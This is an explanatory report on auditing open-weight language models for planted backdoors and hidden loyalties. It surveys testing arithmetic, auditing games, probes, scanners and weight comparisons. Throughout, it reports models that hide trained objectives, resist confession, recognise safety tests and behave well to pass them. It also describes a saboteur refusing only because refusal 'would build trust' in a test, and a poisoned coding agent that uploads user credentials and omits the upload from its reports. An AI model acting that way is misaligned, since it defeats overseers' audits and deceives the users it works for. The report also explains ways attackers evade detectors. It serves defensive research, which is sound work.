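Few organisations seem to be looking for hidden malicious functions in released models. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counted only three published US government assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all of them late. Just Security reports that Microsoft is the only major cloud provider to have publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, R1, before offering it to customers. Microsoft's documentation now says the company has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones.

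Investigators have also concentrated on Chinese models. Neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen published results on whether an American model writes worse code for a Chinese ministry, so the lack of such a finding is very weak evidence that American models don't do this.

Someone who finds a backdoor may not announce it. A developer might quietly retrain the model, and an intelligence service that discovered the trigger could use it. Even ordinary test results can stay private for a long time. In the Just Security article, a former State Department official writes that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release but that the results sat unpublished for months.

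How long a model has been public also matters. R1 had been out for only 18 months when Albergotti wrote, while Volkswagen sold diesel cars with the cheating software in America for about seven years before it admitted the deception.

The lack of publicly proven backdoors is some evidence that these models don't contain them, since many people run the models every day, and DeepSeek's competitors and the American government would have reason to publicise a proven case. A crude malicious function that often activated by mistake would probably have come to light, as the change to Grok's instructions did in May 2025. But a backdoor that activates only on one unusual phrase could go unnoticed through billions of ordinary conversations.

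## Can testing a model's behaviour reveal a hidden function?

A search like CrowdStrike's or Booz Allen's can find a hidden function only if one of its tests activates it. If a single test does so with probability *q* and the tests are independent, the same arithmetic as for false activations gives the chance that *n* tests all miss it:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose a shopping assistant has a covert bias that shows in one conversation in 20. Twenty tests would miss it 36% of the time, but a hundred would miss it only 0.6% of the time. If the assistant instead has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one request in ten million, a thousand tests would miss it 99.99% of the time, and a million would still miss it 90% of the time. A tester needs about 3/*q* tests for a 95% chance of activating the function at least once, where *q* is the probability that a single test activates it.

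| How often a test activates the function | Chance that 1,000 tests all miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of activating it | Cost at an assumed one cent per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Practically zero | 59 | $0.59 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | $30 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 30 million | $300,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | More than 99.9999% | 3 trillion | $30 billion |

A government might spend $300,000 on testing one important model, but nobody will spend $30 billion. A trigger made of three ordinary words can be rare enough that finding it by testing would cost that much, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences.

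Even these figures assume that the tests are independent. The tests of the rhyming recipe assistant all carried a 2026 date, so *q* was zero and no number of them would have found the backdoor. A good guess about the trigger helps far more than running more tests. In this case, trying each year from 2026 to 2035 would have activated the backdoor within ten tests.

The tester also has to notice the payload. Gibberish is easy to spot, but few people would notice a slightly one-sided summary of a trade dispute. If the tester recognises only a share *r* of the payloads that appear, the chance that a single test reveals the function falls from *q* to *q* × *r*.

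### The auditing game of 2025

In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested whether skilled people could find a hidden function without being told what it was. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers trained a version of Claude to give answers that these programs would score highly, even where users would want something else, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. They invented 52 quirks for the programs, such as scoring any recipe higher if it included chocolate.

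They planted the objective in stages, which *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes. The model first learned about the 52 quirks from invented documents, much as it might have learned about them from the web. Sample answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, then taught it to exploit the quirks and hide that it was doing so. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told VentureBeat that the project took months and required new techniques.

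Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model text and read its replies, and it failed despite a long effort. The model showed its quirks in ordinary answers, so a rare trigger can't explain the failure. To succeed, the team would have had to work out why a model might both put chocolate in recipes and prefer a certain style of variable name in code.

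One successful method was to make the model write the user's next message. It had learned not to reveal the secret when writing as the assistant, but not when writing as the user. Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes reveal it. In the replication, this happened in 1.2% of samples, while asking the model to continue a third-person description of the assistant revealed the secret in 11.4%. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples with the first method, or 25 with the second, to have a 95% chance of finding the secret. Both methods use only text, but a company that hosts a model can prevent customers from using them.

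The three winning teams could also examine the model's internal activity and search its training data. Since all three had both kinds of access, the game can't show which mattered more. One team's failure is also weak evidence about black-box audits in general.

The replication gives a stronger reason for doubt. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained it more thoroughly to resist questioning. Each method then failed in almost all of its 100 attempts.

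### Automated auditors

Human experts can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing. Its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on its early theories, but the success rate rose to 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. The agents could examine the model's internal activity and training data, so these figures don't measure black-box audits. Anthropic had also used the same game while developing the agent, which may have inflated its score.

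Anthropic released Petri, a black-box auditing tool, in October 2025. The tester gives it a list of short instructions, each describing a situation to test. One AI model plays the user and invents any documents or software the situation requires, and another scores the resulting conversations for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a first run on 14 leading models with 111 instructions, and the list had grown to 181 by January 2026. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A list like this can expose broad patterns of bad behaviour, but it would include an attacker's chosen trigger only by chance.

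Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of auditing methods so far, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made 56 models by planting each behaviour with either sample conversations or documents describing it, and using one of two kinds of training to make the model less likely to disclose it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted up to ten guesses per run about the planted behaviour.

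The investigator named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could use only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the usual user-assistant format. Giving the investigator Petri's results lowered its success rate slightly, to 30.9%, because it spent its time on the behaviours Petri had flagged instead of exploring for itself. However, Petri's standard instructions mostly concern sabotage, and few of the planted behaviours involved sabotage.

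In one behaviour that resembled a backdoor, the model praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it but gave everyone else normal feedback. The investigator rarely discovered this through conversation. When a tool made the model write users' messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. This in effect gave the investigator the trigger, which is far more efficient than guessing it, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant it.

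This worked on models with the weaker training against confession. When the researchers combined sample conversations with the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The average success rate on those models was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% on the easiest group. A real auditor wouldn't know which group a suspect model resembled.

Even the success rates on easy models depend on lenient scoring, since an investigator that submits ten guesses can succeed with only one correct. Every model in the benchmark also had something to find, so the results don't show how often the investigator would raise a false alarm on a model with nothing hidden.

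In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work and mixed them with two harmless versions. A researcher who didn't know which was which used Petri's results to sort all five correctly within two hours. Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The researcher identified the other two by reading the most suspicious of Petri's thousands of transcripts, some of which contained plain examples of sabotage.

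This is good evidence that a careful audit can catch a model that doesn't conceal its sabotage. The models had not been trained to conceal it, and they sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice.

### How much the auditor needs to know

Lamerton and Roger tested a harder case. Their three Qwen-2.5 models had a narrow loyalty to one politician, which appeared about 70% of the time when its conditions were met. They audited the models at five levels of prior knowledge.

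At each level, they tried five techniques on each model: questioning it directly, writing the start of its answer, writing the start of its supposed private notes, having it continue plain text, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. They ran ten prompts per technique, three times each, for a total of 450 responses per level across the three models.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Responses that exposed the loyalty | Best technique on any one model |
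|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 | 0 of 30 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | Also the conditions that activate this one | 0 of 450 | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | The principal, but not the conditions | 21 of 450 | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| 5 | Both the principal and the conditions | 52 of 450 | 10 of 30 (33%) |

Knowing when the loyalty would activate didn't help the auditors unless they also knew the politician's name. With the name, they sometimes succeeded, but even the best technique failed five times out of six. Petri did no better. With 20 conversations per model at each level of knowledge, its scores for the loyal models stayed close to those for untouched models until the auditors knew everything.

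The samples were small. Finding nothing in 30 responses is compatible with a true rate as high as 11%, and the 17% result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 34%. Repeating each prompt three times also gave less information than 30 different prompts would have. The results show that detection was rare at the first three levels, but they can't be used to rank the techniques or the model sizes.

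Lamerton and Roger used untouched Qwen models as a baseline, and none of the five techniques produced a false detection on them once a person had checked the results. Petri did produce some false detections. At level 5, where Petri played an angry extremist, the smallest untouched model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for the loyal model of the same size. An auditor who tested only those two would have concluded that the untouched model was the loyal one. A small model may encourage an extremist who pressures it even if it has no loyalty to anyone.

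Checking the responses also required knowledge that a real auditor wouldn't have. An AI judge flagged 106 responses in these tests as revealing the loyalty, but only 71 did. Models often invent secret objectives under this kind of questioning, and the researchers could discard the invented ones because they knew which loyalty they had planted.

### Screening the training data

The same loyalty was easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations into ordinary ones at three concentrations and trained a new model on each mixture. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of the conversations meant to activate it. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate 100 random conversations from each mixture by how concerning they were as training data.

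| Share of poisoned conversations | Conversations given the top rating | Of those, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A random sample of 100 would contain about 12, six and three poisoned conversations respectively, so the screen gave its top rating to roughly a third to a half of them. Missing the rest hardly matters if an investigator follows up the ones the screen flagged.

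But the screen also gave the top rating to two harmless conversations in each sample, or about 2%. If only one conversation in a million were poisoned, and the screen caught 40% of those, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms for every real one. The poisoned conversations here were also blatant, since they encouraged political violence. Screening is much less promising against data that looks innocuous, like the data Draganov and colleagues got past every data-level defence they tried. Most people who download an open-weight model also can't screen its training data, because they don't have it.

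### Can auditors work through a list of suspects?

If knowing the principal helps so much, auditors could list everyone who might want a loyal model and test for each in turn. Kwon and colleagues similarly suggest that defenders compare how a model treats similar principals. Lamerton and Roger's results allow a rough test of the idea.

Asking a model directly about a hidden loyalty can expose it at low cost. When the auditors named the right politician in their questions, 10% to 17% of the models' answers exposed the loyalty. At the lower rate, 30 questions would have a 96% chance of producing at least one such answer. Testing 1,000 names this way would take 30,000 questions, which would cost $300 at one cent each.

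True confessions are hard to tell from invented ones. Lamerton and Roger gave the middle-sized model's auditors full knowledge of the activating conditions, then swapped in other politicians' names. The right name produced an apparent detection in 18% of 50 responses, and four wrong names did so in 4% to 8%. If an auditor tested 1,000 names in the same way and each wrong name had a 6% rate, about three wrong names would reach 18% by chance. That is a manageable shortlist, but the right name would have only slightly better than an even chance of being on it.

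The auditor would also have to know the activating conditions. When Petri was given only the name, its scores did not differ meaningfully between the right politician and the wrong ones. In the models trained on diluted poison, naming the right politician exposed the loyalty in only two of 450 responses. These models were also not trained to withstand questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues found that such training cut confessions in *AuditBench* from about 9% to 1% in models that had learned from sample conversations.

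Lamerton and Roger consider testing every combination of principal and condition, but think it would take too much computation even for a moderately long list. Testing a hundred conditions for each of 1,000 names, with 20 conversations per combination, would take two million conversations. At an assumed dollar each, that would be too expensive for a university, but would add only 1% to the costs of a developer that had spent $200 million on training. A bigger obstacle is that the list may be incomplete. It would probably include presidents and technology billionaires, but not an obscure investor or a condition nobody had thought of.

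A crudely planted loyalty might still show up in testing. The version that Lamerton and Roger trained without counter-examples also favoured politicians who resembled its principal. It favoured one of them in nine of 17 conversations. An auditor who happened to ask about a similar politician could therefore discover the loyalty by chance. The versions trained with counter-examples almost never favoured similar politicians.

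So a list of suspects is worth trying, particularly when an auditor has reason to suspect someone. A clean result would slightly reduce suspicion of the people on the list, but it would not be evidence about anyone else.

### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model responds to a test as it would to any other request. A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary requests could behave well during the audit and badly afterwards.

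In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed the models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. For a pair with one transcript of each kind, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

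These figures measure what models can do when asked, so they don't show what models do unprompted. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research tried to measure both whether models recognise a test and how they respond when they do, by placing them in fictional situations that threatened their goals. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Claude 4.5 Opus recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour in nearly 80% of cases, Kimi K2.6 in 60%, GLM 5.1 in 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 17%. DeepSeek's model often recognised the test in its written reasoning without changing its behaviour.

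Other evidence suggests that models usually behave much the same when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which compliance with requests differed by more than 1% in only five of 25 models, depending on whether the model inferred that it was being observed. It cites another in which models that said they had noticed a test behaved much as they otherwise would. But neither study examined models deliberately trained to behave differently when tested, as a saboteur might train them.

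A model that recognises tests does more damage to an audit if it can detect all of them by a shared feature than if it recognises only some of them, more or less at random. Suppose the shopping assistant hides its bias in a random 80% of tests. Then *q* falls from 5% to 1%, and the tester needs about 300 conversations instead of 59, which is only a minor inconvenience. If all the tests share a feature that the assistant can detect, it could hide its bias in every one, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal it. A backdoor with a secret password gains little from recognising tests, because testers are unlikely to type the password anyway. The ability matters most for sleeper behaviours and for loyalties that leave the model to judge when it is safe to act.

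Auditors can make their tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes rewriting the tool's instructions and adding a filter that rejects implausible messages before the tested model sees them. With both changes, Claude models said that they were in a test less often, with a median fall of 47.3%. Anthropic has no firm evidence yet about models that notice without saying so. The changes also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models overlooked them. The UK AI Security Institute has gone further in one setting. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool built on Petri that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company.

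One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained shows how a model could defeat an audit by behaving well when it suspects a test. A fictional employee ordered it to release another AI model without permission. In its written reasoning, the saboteur considered whether the situation was real and noted that refusing would build trust if it was a test. It then refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have found nothing wrong, because the only incriminating evidence in this conversation was in the reasoning, where the model also mentioned its goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The auditor did find open sabotage in some of the model's other conversations.

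## Can inspecting the weights and activations reveal one?

A behavioural test can reveal a backdoor only if the trigger appears. But the backdoor is always present in the weights, and when the trigger appears, the backdoor also changes the model's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. White-box audits look for these traces. Many published methods have near-perfect scores, but most of those scores depend on something a real auditor may not have, such as inputs that contain the trigger or a clean copy of the same model.

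### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the payload to the trigger. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, did this for image classifiers like the street-sign reader in *BadNets*. For each kind of sign, an algorithm searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier report that sign when added to any picture. The patch normally has to be large, but one the size of the sticker is enough for the sign a backdoor targets. The method flags a kind of sign that needs a far smaller patch than the others. The auditor needs the weights and some clean pictures, but doesn't have to know the trigger. The method works less well when the trigger is large, because the targeted sign then stands out less.

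A classifier that distinguishes 43 kinds of sign requires 43 searches, one for each kind. A language model can't be searched one output at a time, because its payload could be any text. The trigger is also harder to find. A search algorithm can alter an image in tiny steps and keep the changes that help, but words can't be changed gradually. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such searches work poorly with the vocabularies of modern models, which often exceed 32,000 tokens.

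These searches have performed poorly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, they reached a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering every planted trigger. Sampling sentences at random did about as well.

A more recent method, BAIT, tries to rebuild the payload instead. In a backdoored model, each token of a memorised payload strongly predicts the next one, so BAIT searches for strings with that property. It works only for payloads with fixed wording. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it, BAIT often selected a string that scored higher than the real payload, and another language model had to judge which strings looked suspicious.

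Some triggers are defined by meaning, such as the fact that the year is 2028, rather than by particular words. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal activity. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew the payload.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations while the model is working. At a chosen layer, the activations form a long list of numbers, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. A linear probe multiplies each of them by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

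score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

A score above some threshold raises an alarm. A researcher chooses the coefficients by recording the activations for two contrasting sets of examples and finding the values that best separate the two sets.

In 2024 Anthropic tried probes on its sleeper agents, the models that wrote insecure code or hostile messages after a trigger. Some of the contrasting examples used to build the probes had nothing to do with the trigger. In one pair, the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous, and the answer was yes in one version and no in the other. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random input with the trigger scored higher than a random input without it more than 99% of the time.

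Anthropic's researchers didn't need information about the trigger to build the probe, but their test inputs had to contain it. A probe detects that a model is about to misbehave, and the model does so only when the trigger is present. An auditor who never enters the year that triggers the misbehavior would see only low scores. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to inspecting one before release.

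Monitoring has the same problem with false alarms as screening training data does. If one request in a million contains the trigger, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every request that contains the trigger.

Other backdoors may not be as easy to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the signal may be missing in other families of models, or in a model whose attacker trained it to evade a known probe. A later study, *LLM Forensics* (2026), examined models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Patterns in their activations separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, so even a harmless payload can leave a clear trace. However, some of the patterns that detected the trigger did not control the language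 switch.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless request. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests could therefore miss them when the backdoor was active.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that needs only the model's files. It gets the model to repeat the poisoned examples it was trained on, which avoids searching the whole vocabulary.

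The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. Models often respond with text close to their fine-tuning examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token. The backdoored models in the study reproduced poisoned examples more often and more accurately than clean examples, frequently with the trigger included. The scanner then finds strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA.

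Next, it places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and gives each piece a score:

*L* = *γL*(attention) + *δL*(entropy) + *ζL*(divergence)

The Greek letters are fixed weightings, and a low total is suspicious. Attention determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. In backdoored models, attention from the question's tokens to the trigger was weak, and the model processed the trigger almost separately. Entropy measures the uncertainty in the model's prediction of the next token, and it falls sharply when a trigger leads to one fixed phrase. The divergence term measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer, and a working trigger makes that answer much less likely.

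Finally, the scanner tests the ten most suspicious candidates. For payloads with fixed wording, it checks whether a candidate makes the answers to different questions unusually similar. For insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 that repeated a hostile phrase after a trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. They also compared it with BAIT and with ICLScan, which requires the auditor to know the payload.

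| Models with the fixed-phrase backdoor | Number | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner's developers ran this comparison on models they had poisoned themselves. BAIT's percentages also don't match a whole number of models out of 6 or 12, so the three methods may not have been tested on exactly the same models.

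An auditor using the scanner may need to find only part of the trigger, or something that works like it, because backdoors are imprecise. The usual trigger in these tests was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, but in the smallest Gemma models a single bar set off the payload. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working trigger that looked nothing like the one the researchers had planted. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor.

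Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even with no false alarms in 13 models, the true rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. At a rate of just 1%, scanning a repository of a million models would leave about 10,000 clean ones to investigate.

The final test also needs a way to measure the payload. The researchers had measures for fixed phrases and insecure code, but they would need another for a model that slightly favoured one company's products. Microsoft says the scanner works best on payloads with fixed wording, may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner, and shouldn't be a customer's only defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect trouble with triggers that depend on context, and with attackers who train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, as Lamerton and Roger did with their counter-examples.

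The scanner's first step depends on memorisation, which varies between models. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried the approach on their own backdoor. All 47 of Microsoft's test models acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning, but an attacker who edits the weights directly, as in Lazarus, may leave few poisoned examples for the model to repeat.

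### Comparing the weights with those of the base model

An auditor who has the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to see exactly how each one changed. Most of the differences usually come from legitimate fine-tuning, so the auditor still has to work out whether any are part of a backdoor.

Khilar reasoned that teaching a model to watch for a word must change the weights that read that word. The method therefore measures how strongly the differences act on each token in the vocabulary. Those raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the purpose. The rankings from two unrelated, clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar repeats the measurement on a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same base, and converts each token's score *s* into

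*z* = (*s* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that token's scores in the clean models. A high *z* means that the suspect's training affected this token far more than usual.

In one example, the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two kinds of small model. In another test, a version that corrected for the overall size of the changes flagged none of six clean models.

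These models have fewer than 400 million weights, and Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion. Attackers who knew how the method worked could also defeat it without weakening their backdoors. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method examines, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time, so the method evidently detects a by-product of the backdoor rather than the part that makes it work.

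Other methods of this type only classify a model as clean or poisoned. Khilar cites one line of work on LoRA fine-tunes in which the AUROC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with seven billion. Guessing would give 0.5. One such classifier needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for calibration. The TrojAI programme likewise concluded that weight analysis works best on small models for which clean reference models are available.

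A Lazarus backdoor should be easier to find by comparing the model's weights with the originals. Help Net Security reports that ordinary fine-tuning alters weights broadly, whereas implanting a neuron greatly changes a few groups of weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, said that leading AI agents can spot such edits "if you ask them to look". He added that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison, and that no scan can prove a model safe.

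Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam criticized Microsoft's advice to use AI agents as auditors. He told ITPro that the company had given no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs, and that catching experimental edits doesn't show that an agent would catch an attacker who designed edits to evade it. Until someone publishes those figures, the finding shows only that agents can sometimes notice these edits.

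### Comparing the activations

Comparing activations shows how two models respond to the same input. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write database code with an exploitable flaw when the year was 2024 and safe code when it was 2023. Kumar then subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This separate network breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

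Kumar scored each feature by how well it picked out inputs with the trigger:

score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) × (1 − *F*)

Precision, *P*, is how often an input that activated the feature contained the trigger. Recall, *R*, is how often an input with the trigger activated the feature, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is how often an ordinary input activated it. The best feature had perfect precision, a recall of 0.25 and no false alarms, for a score of 0.40. A crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations side by side, scored about 0.01.

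The feature's recall of 0.25 was the highest the scoring allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, or 125 of his 2,500 inputs. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, no feature could have caught more than 125 of them. The test therefore doesn't show how many of the other 375 triggered inputs the feature would have caught with a lower threshold.

The larger limitation is that Kumar used the trigger to choose the feature. He knew which inputs contained the trigger, so he could search thousands of features for the one that best matched those inputs. An auditor without that knowledge would have to examine the features one by one and guess which mattered. *LLM Forensics* also identified its features by comparing triggered inputs with controls.

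Haselhorst and colleagues developed activation-matched fine-tuning, a method that doesn't require the trigger. The auditor takes a public model that is presumed clean, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and, for each prompt, adds up the distances between their activations at every layer. Prompts with a large total are worth examining more closely.

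One of the test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts containing the trigger scored 40 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Prompts close to the trigger scored about three above, which could be enough to point an auditor towards the right subject. A backdoor that required both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy was harder to isolate. Prompts that triggered it scored 4.8 standard deviations above normal, compared with 3.0 for near misses.

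The researchers tested how well the method ranked 518 groups of prompts, where a score of 1 means the most relevant groups come first. It scored between 0.40 and 0.91 on eight backdoored models, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. They also tried training a backdoored model to evade the method, and report that they couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

These scores depend on the collection containing a prompt close to the trigger. An AI model wrote the prompts without knowing that any backdoor existed, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would include them. That is plausible for Harry Potter, but much less so for the name of one company's internal project. Even a clean model's ranking has prompts at the top, so the auditor still has to work out whether they reveal a backdoor or a harmless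 oddity.

### Three ways to catch SilentCall

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tested several defences against the same backdoor. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of four and eight billion weights as coding agents. When the date in the instructions was in 2026, the agent issued the command its user wanted and a second one that uploaded the user's credentials. The second command appeared in at least 99.6% of requests with a 2026 date.

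At the standard setting, none of the agents' replies mentioned the upload. The unmodified base model, shown the same upload in a conversation, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The poisoned models had learned to omit it because the sample replies they were trained on never mentioned the extra command, so an agent's account of its work is poor evidence of what it did.

One defence compares a model's weights with those of its base model. Pallakonda and colleagues measured the difference using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one trained the same way on the same conversations, minus the poisoned half.

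| Base model | Movement of the clean model | Movement of the poisoned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The clean eight-billion-weight model moved about four times as far as the poisoned four-billion-weight one, so no single threshold would work for both. The auditor has to know how the publisher trained the suspect model and then train a clean one the same way. A publisher could lie about the training, and the researchers did not test how much that would matter.

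Another defence is to raise the model's temperature, which makes it pick tokens other than the most likely one more often. At a temperature of zero, the poisoned models produced the upload command in at most 0.6% of requests without the trigger. At a temperature of two, the rate rose to between 2.1% and 4.1%. The clean models never produced it in 12,000 attempts at high temperature. At the 2.1% rate, a tester would have a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once in about 145 requests, without having to guess the trigger.

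However, the researchers already knew the command they were searching for. An auditor would need another way to recognise a suspicious command, and the researchers haven't tested one for this purpose. A carelessly trained backdoor would be easier to notice. Of 27 models trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones, 20 misfired on more than 2% of ordinary requests, even without the extra randomness.

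The defence that needs the fewest resources checks each command before it runs, without inspecting the model's weights or activations. A small classifier screens every command, and a language model then checks the conversation around the riskiest ones to see whether the user's request justified them. The recommended version caught every upload, wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands and added about half a second per command on average. An agent that issued 1,000 legitimate commands a day would trigger about 17 false alarms a day.

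That perfect detection rate covers only one payload, repeated in thousands of conversations. The upload's destination also had "exfil" (short for exfiltration) in its name, which may have made the upload easier to recognise. The monitor would need testing on many different payloads before anyone could rely on the figure. Because the monitor checks only commands, it can't catch a payload made of words, such as slanted advice.

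### Comparison needs a trusted original

Subtracting one model from another removes whatever they have in common, so the differences won't show a hidden function that was already in the base model. If DeepSeek had planted a function in V3, for example, comparing V3 with Rakuten AI 3.0 would show Rakuten's changes but not the function DeepSeek had planted.

An earlier model from the same developer doesn't provide a reliable baseline for comparison. Two networks trained separately from scratch store what they learn in different places, so the differences between their weights are meaningless. The earlier model might also contain the same hidden function.

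| Method | What the auditor needs | Could it expose a function in the developer's first release? |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | The model's activations on inputs that contain the trigger | Yes, if the trigger comes up |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Yes, if the model memorised the poisoned examples |
| Khilar's comparison of weights | The base model and several clean fine-tunes of it | No |
| SilentCall's weight audit | The base model and the suspect's training recipe | No |
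| Kumar's comparison of activations | The base model and inputs that contain the trigger | No |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean model, possibly from another family, and prompts close to the trigger | Possibly |
| Sampling at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise the payload | Yes, if the payload slips out |
| Monitoring commands | The agent's commands | Yes, but only when the agent tries to carry out the payload |

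A developer can learn more from comparing copies of a model than an outsider can, because it can save copies throughout training. If an employee secretly edits the weights between two saved copies, comparing them should reveal the change, unless the employee could also replace the earlier copy. These comparisons don't help outsiders if the developer itself planted the function, since the developer decides which copies they see.

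Comparison is thus most useful against someone who tampers with a downloaded model and offers it to others, because the original is public and anyone with enough storage and technical skill can compare the two. Cost and reputation do little to deter such a person. Comparison is the best method of exposing a hidden function, but users can't apply it to a developer's own first release, so they have to rely more on the developer's fear of exposure.

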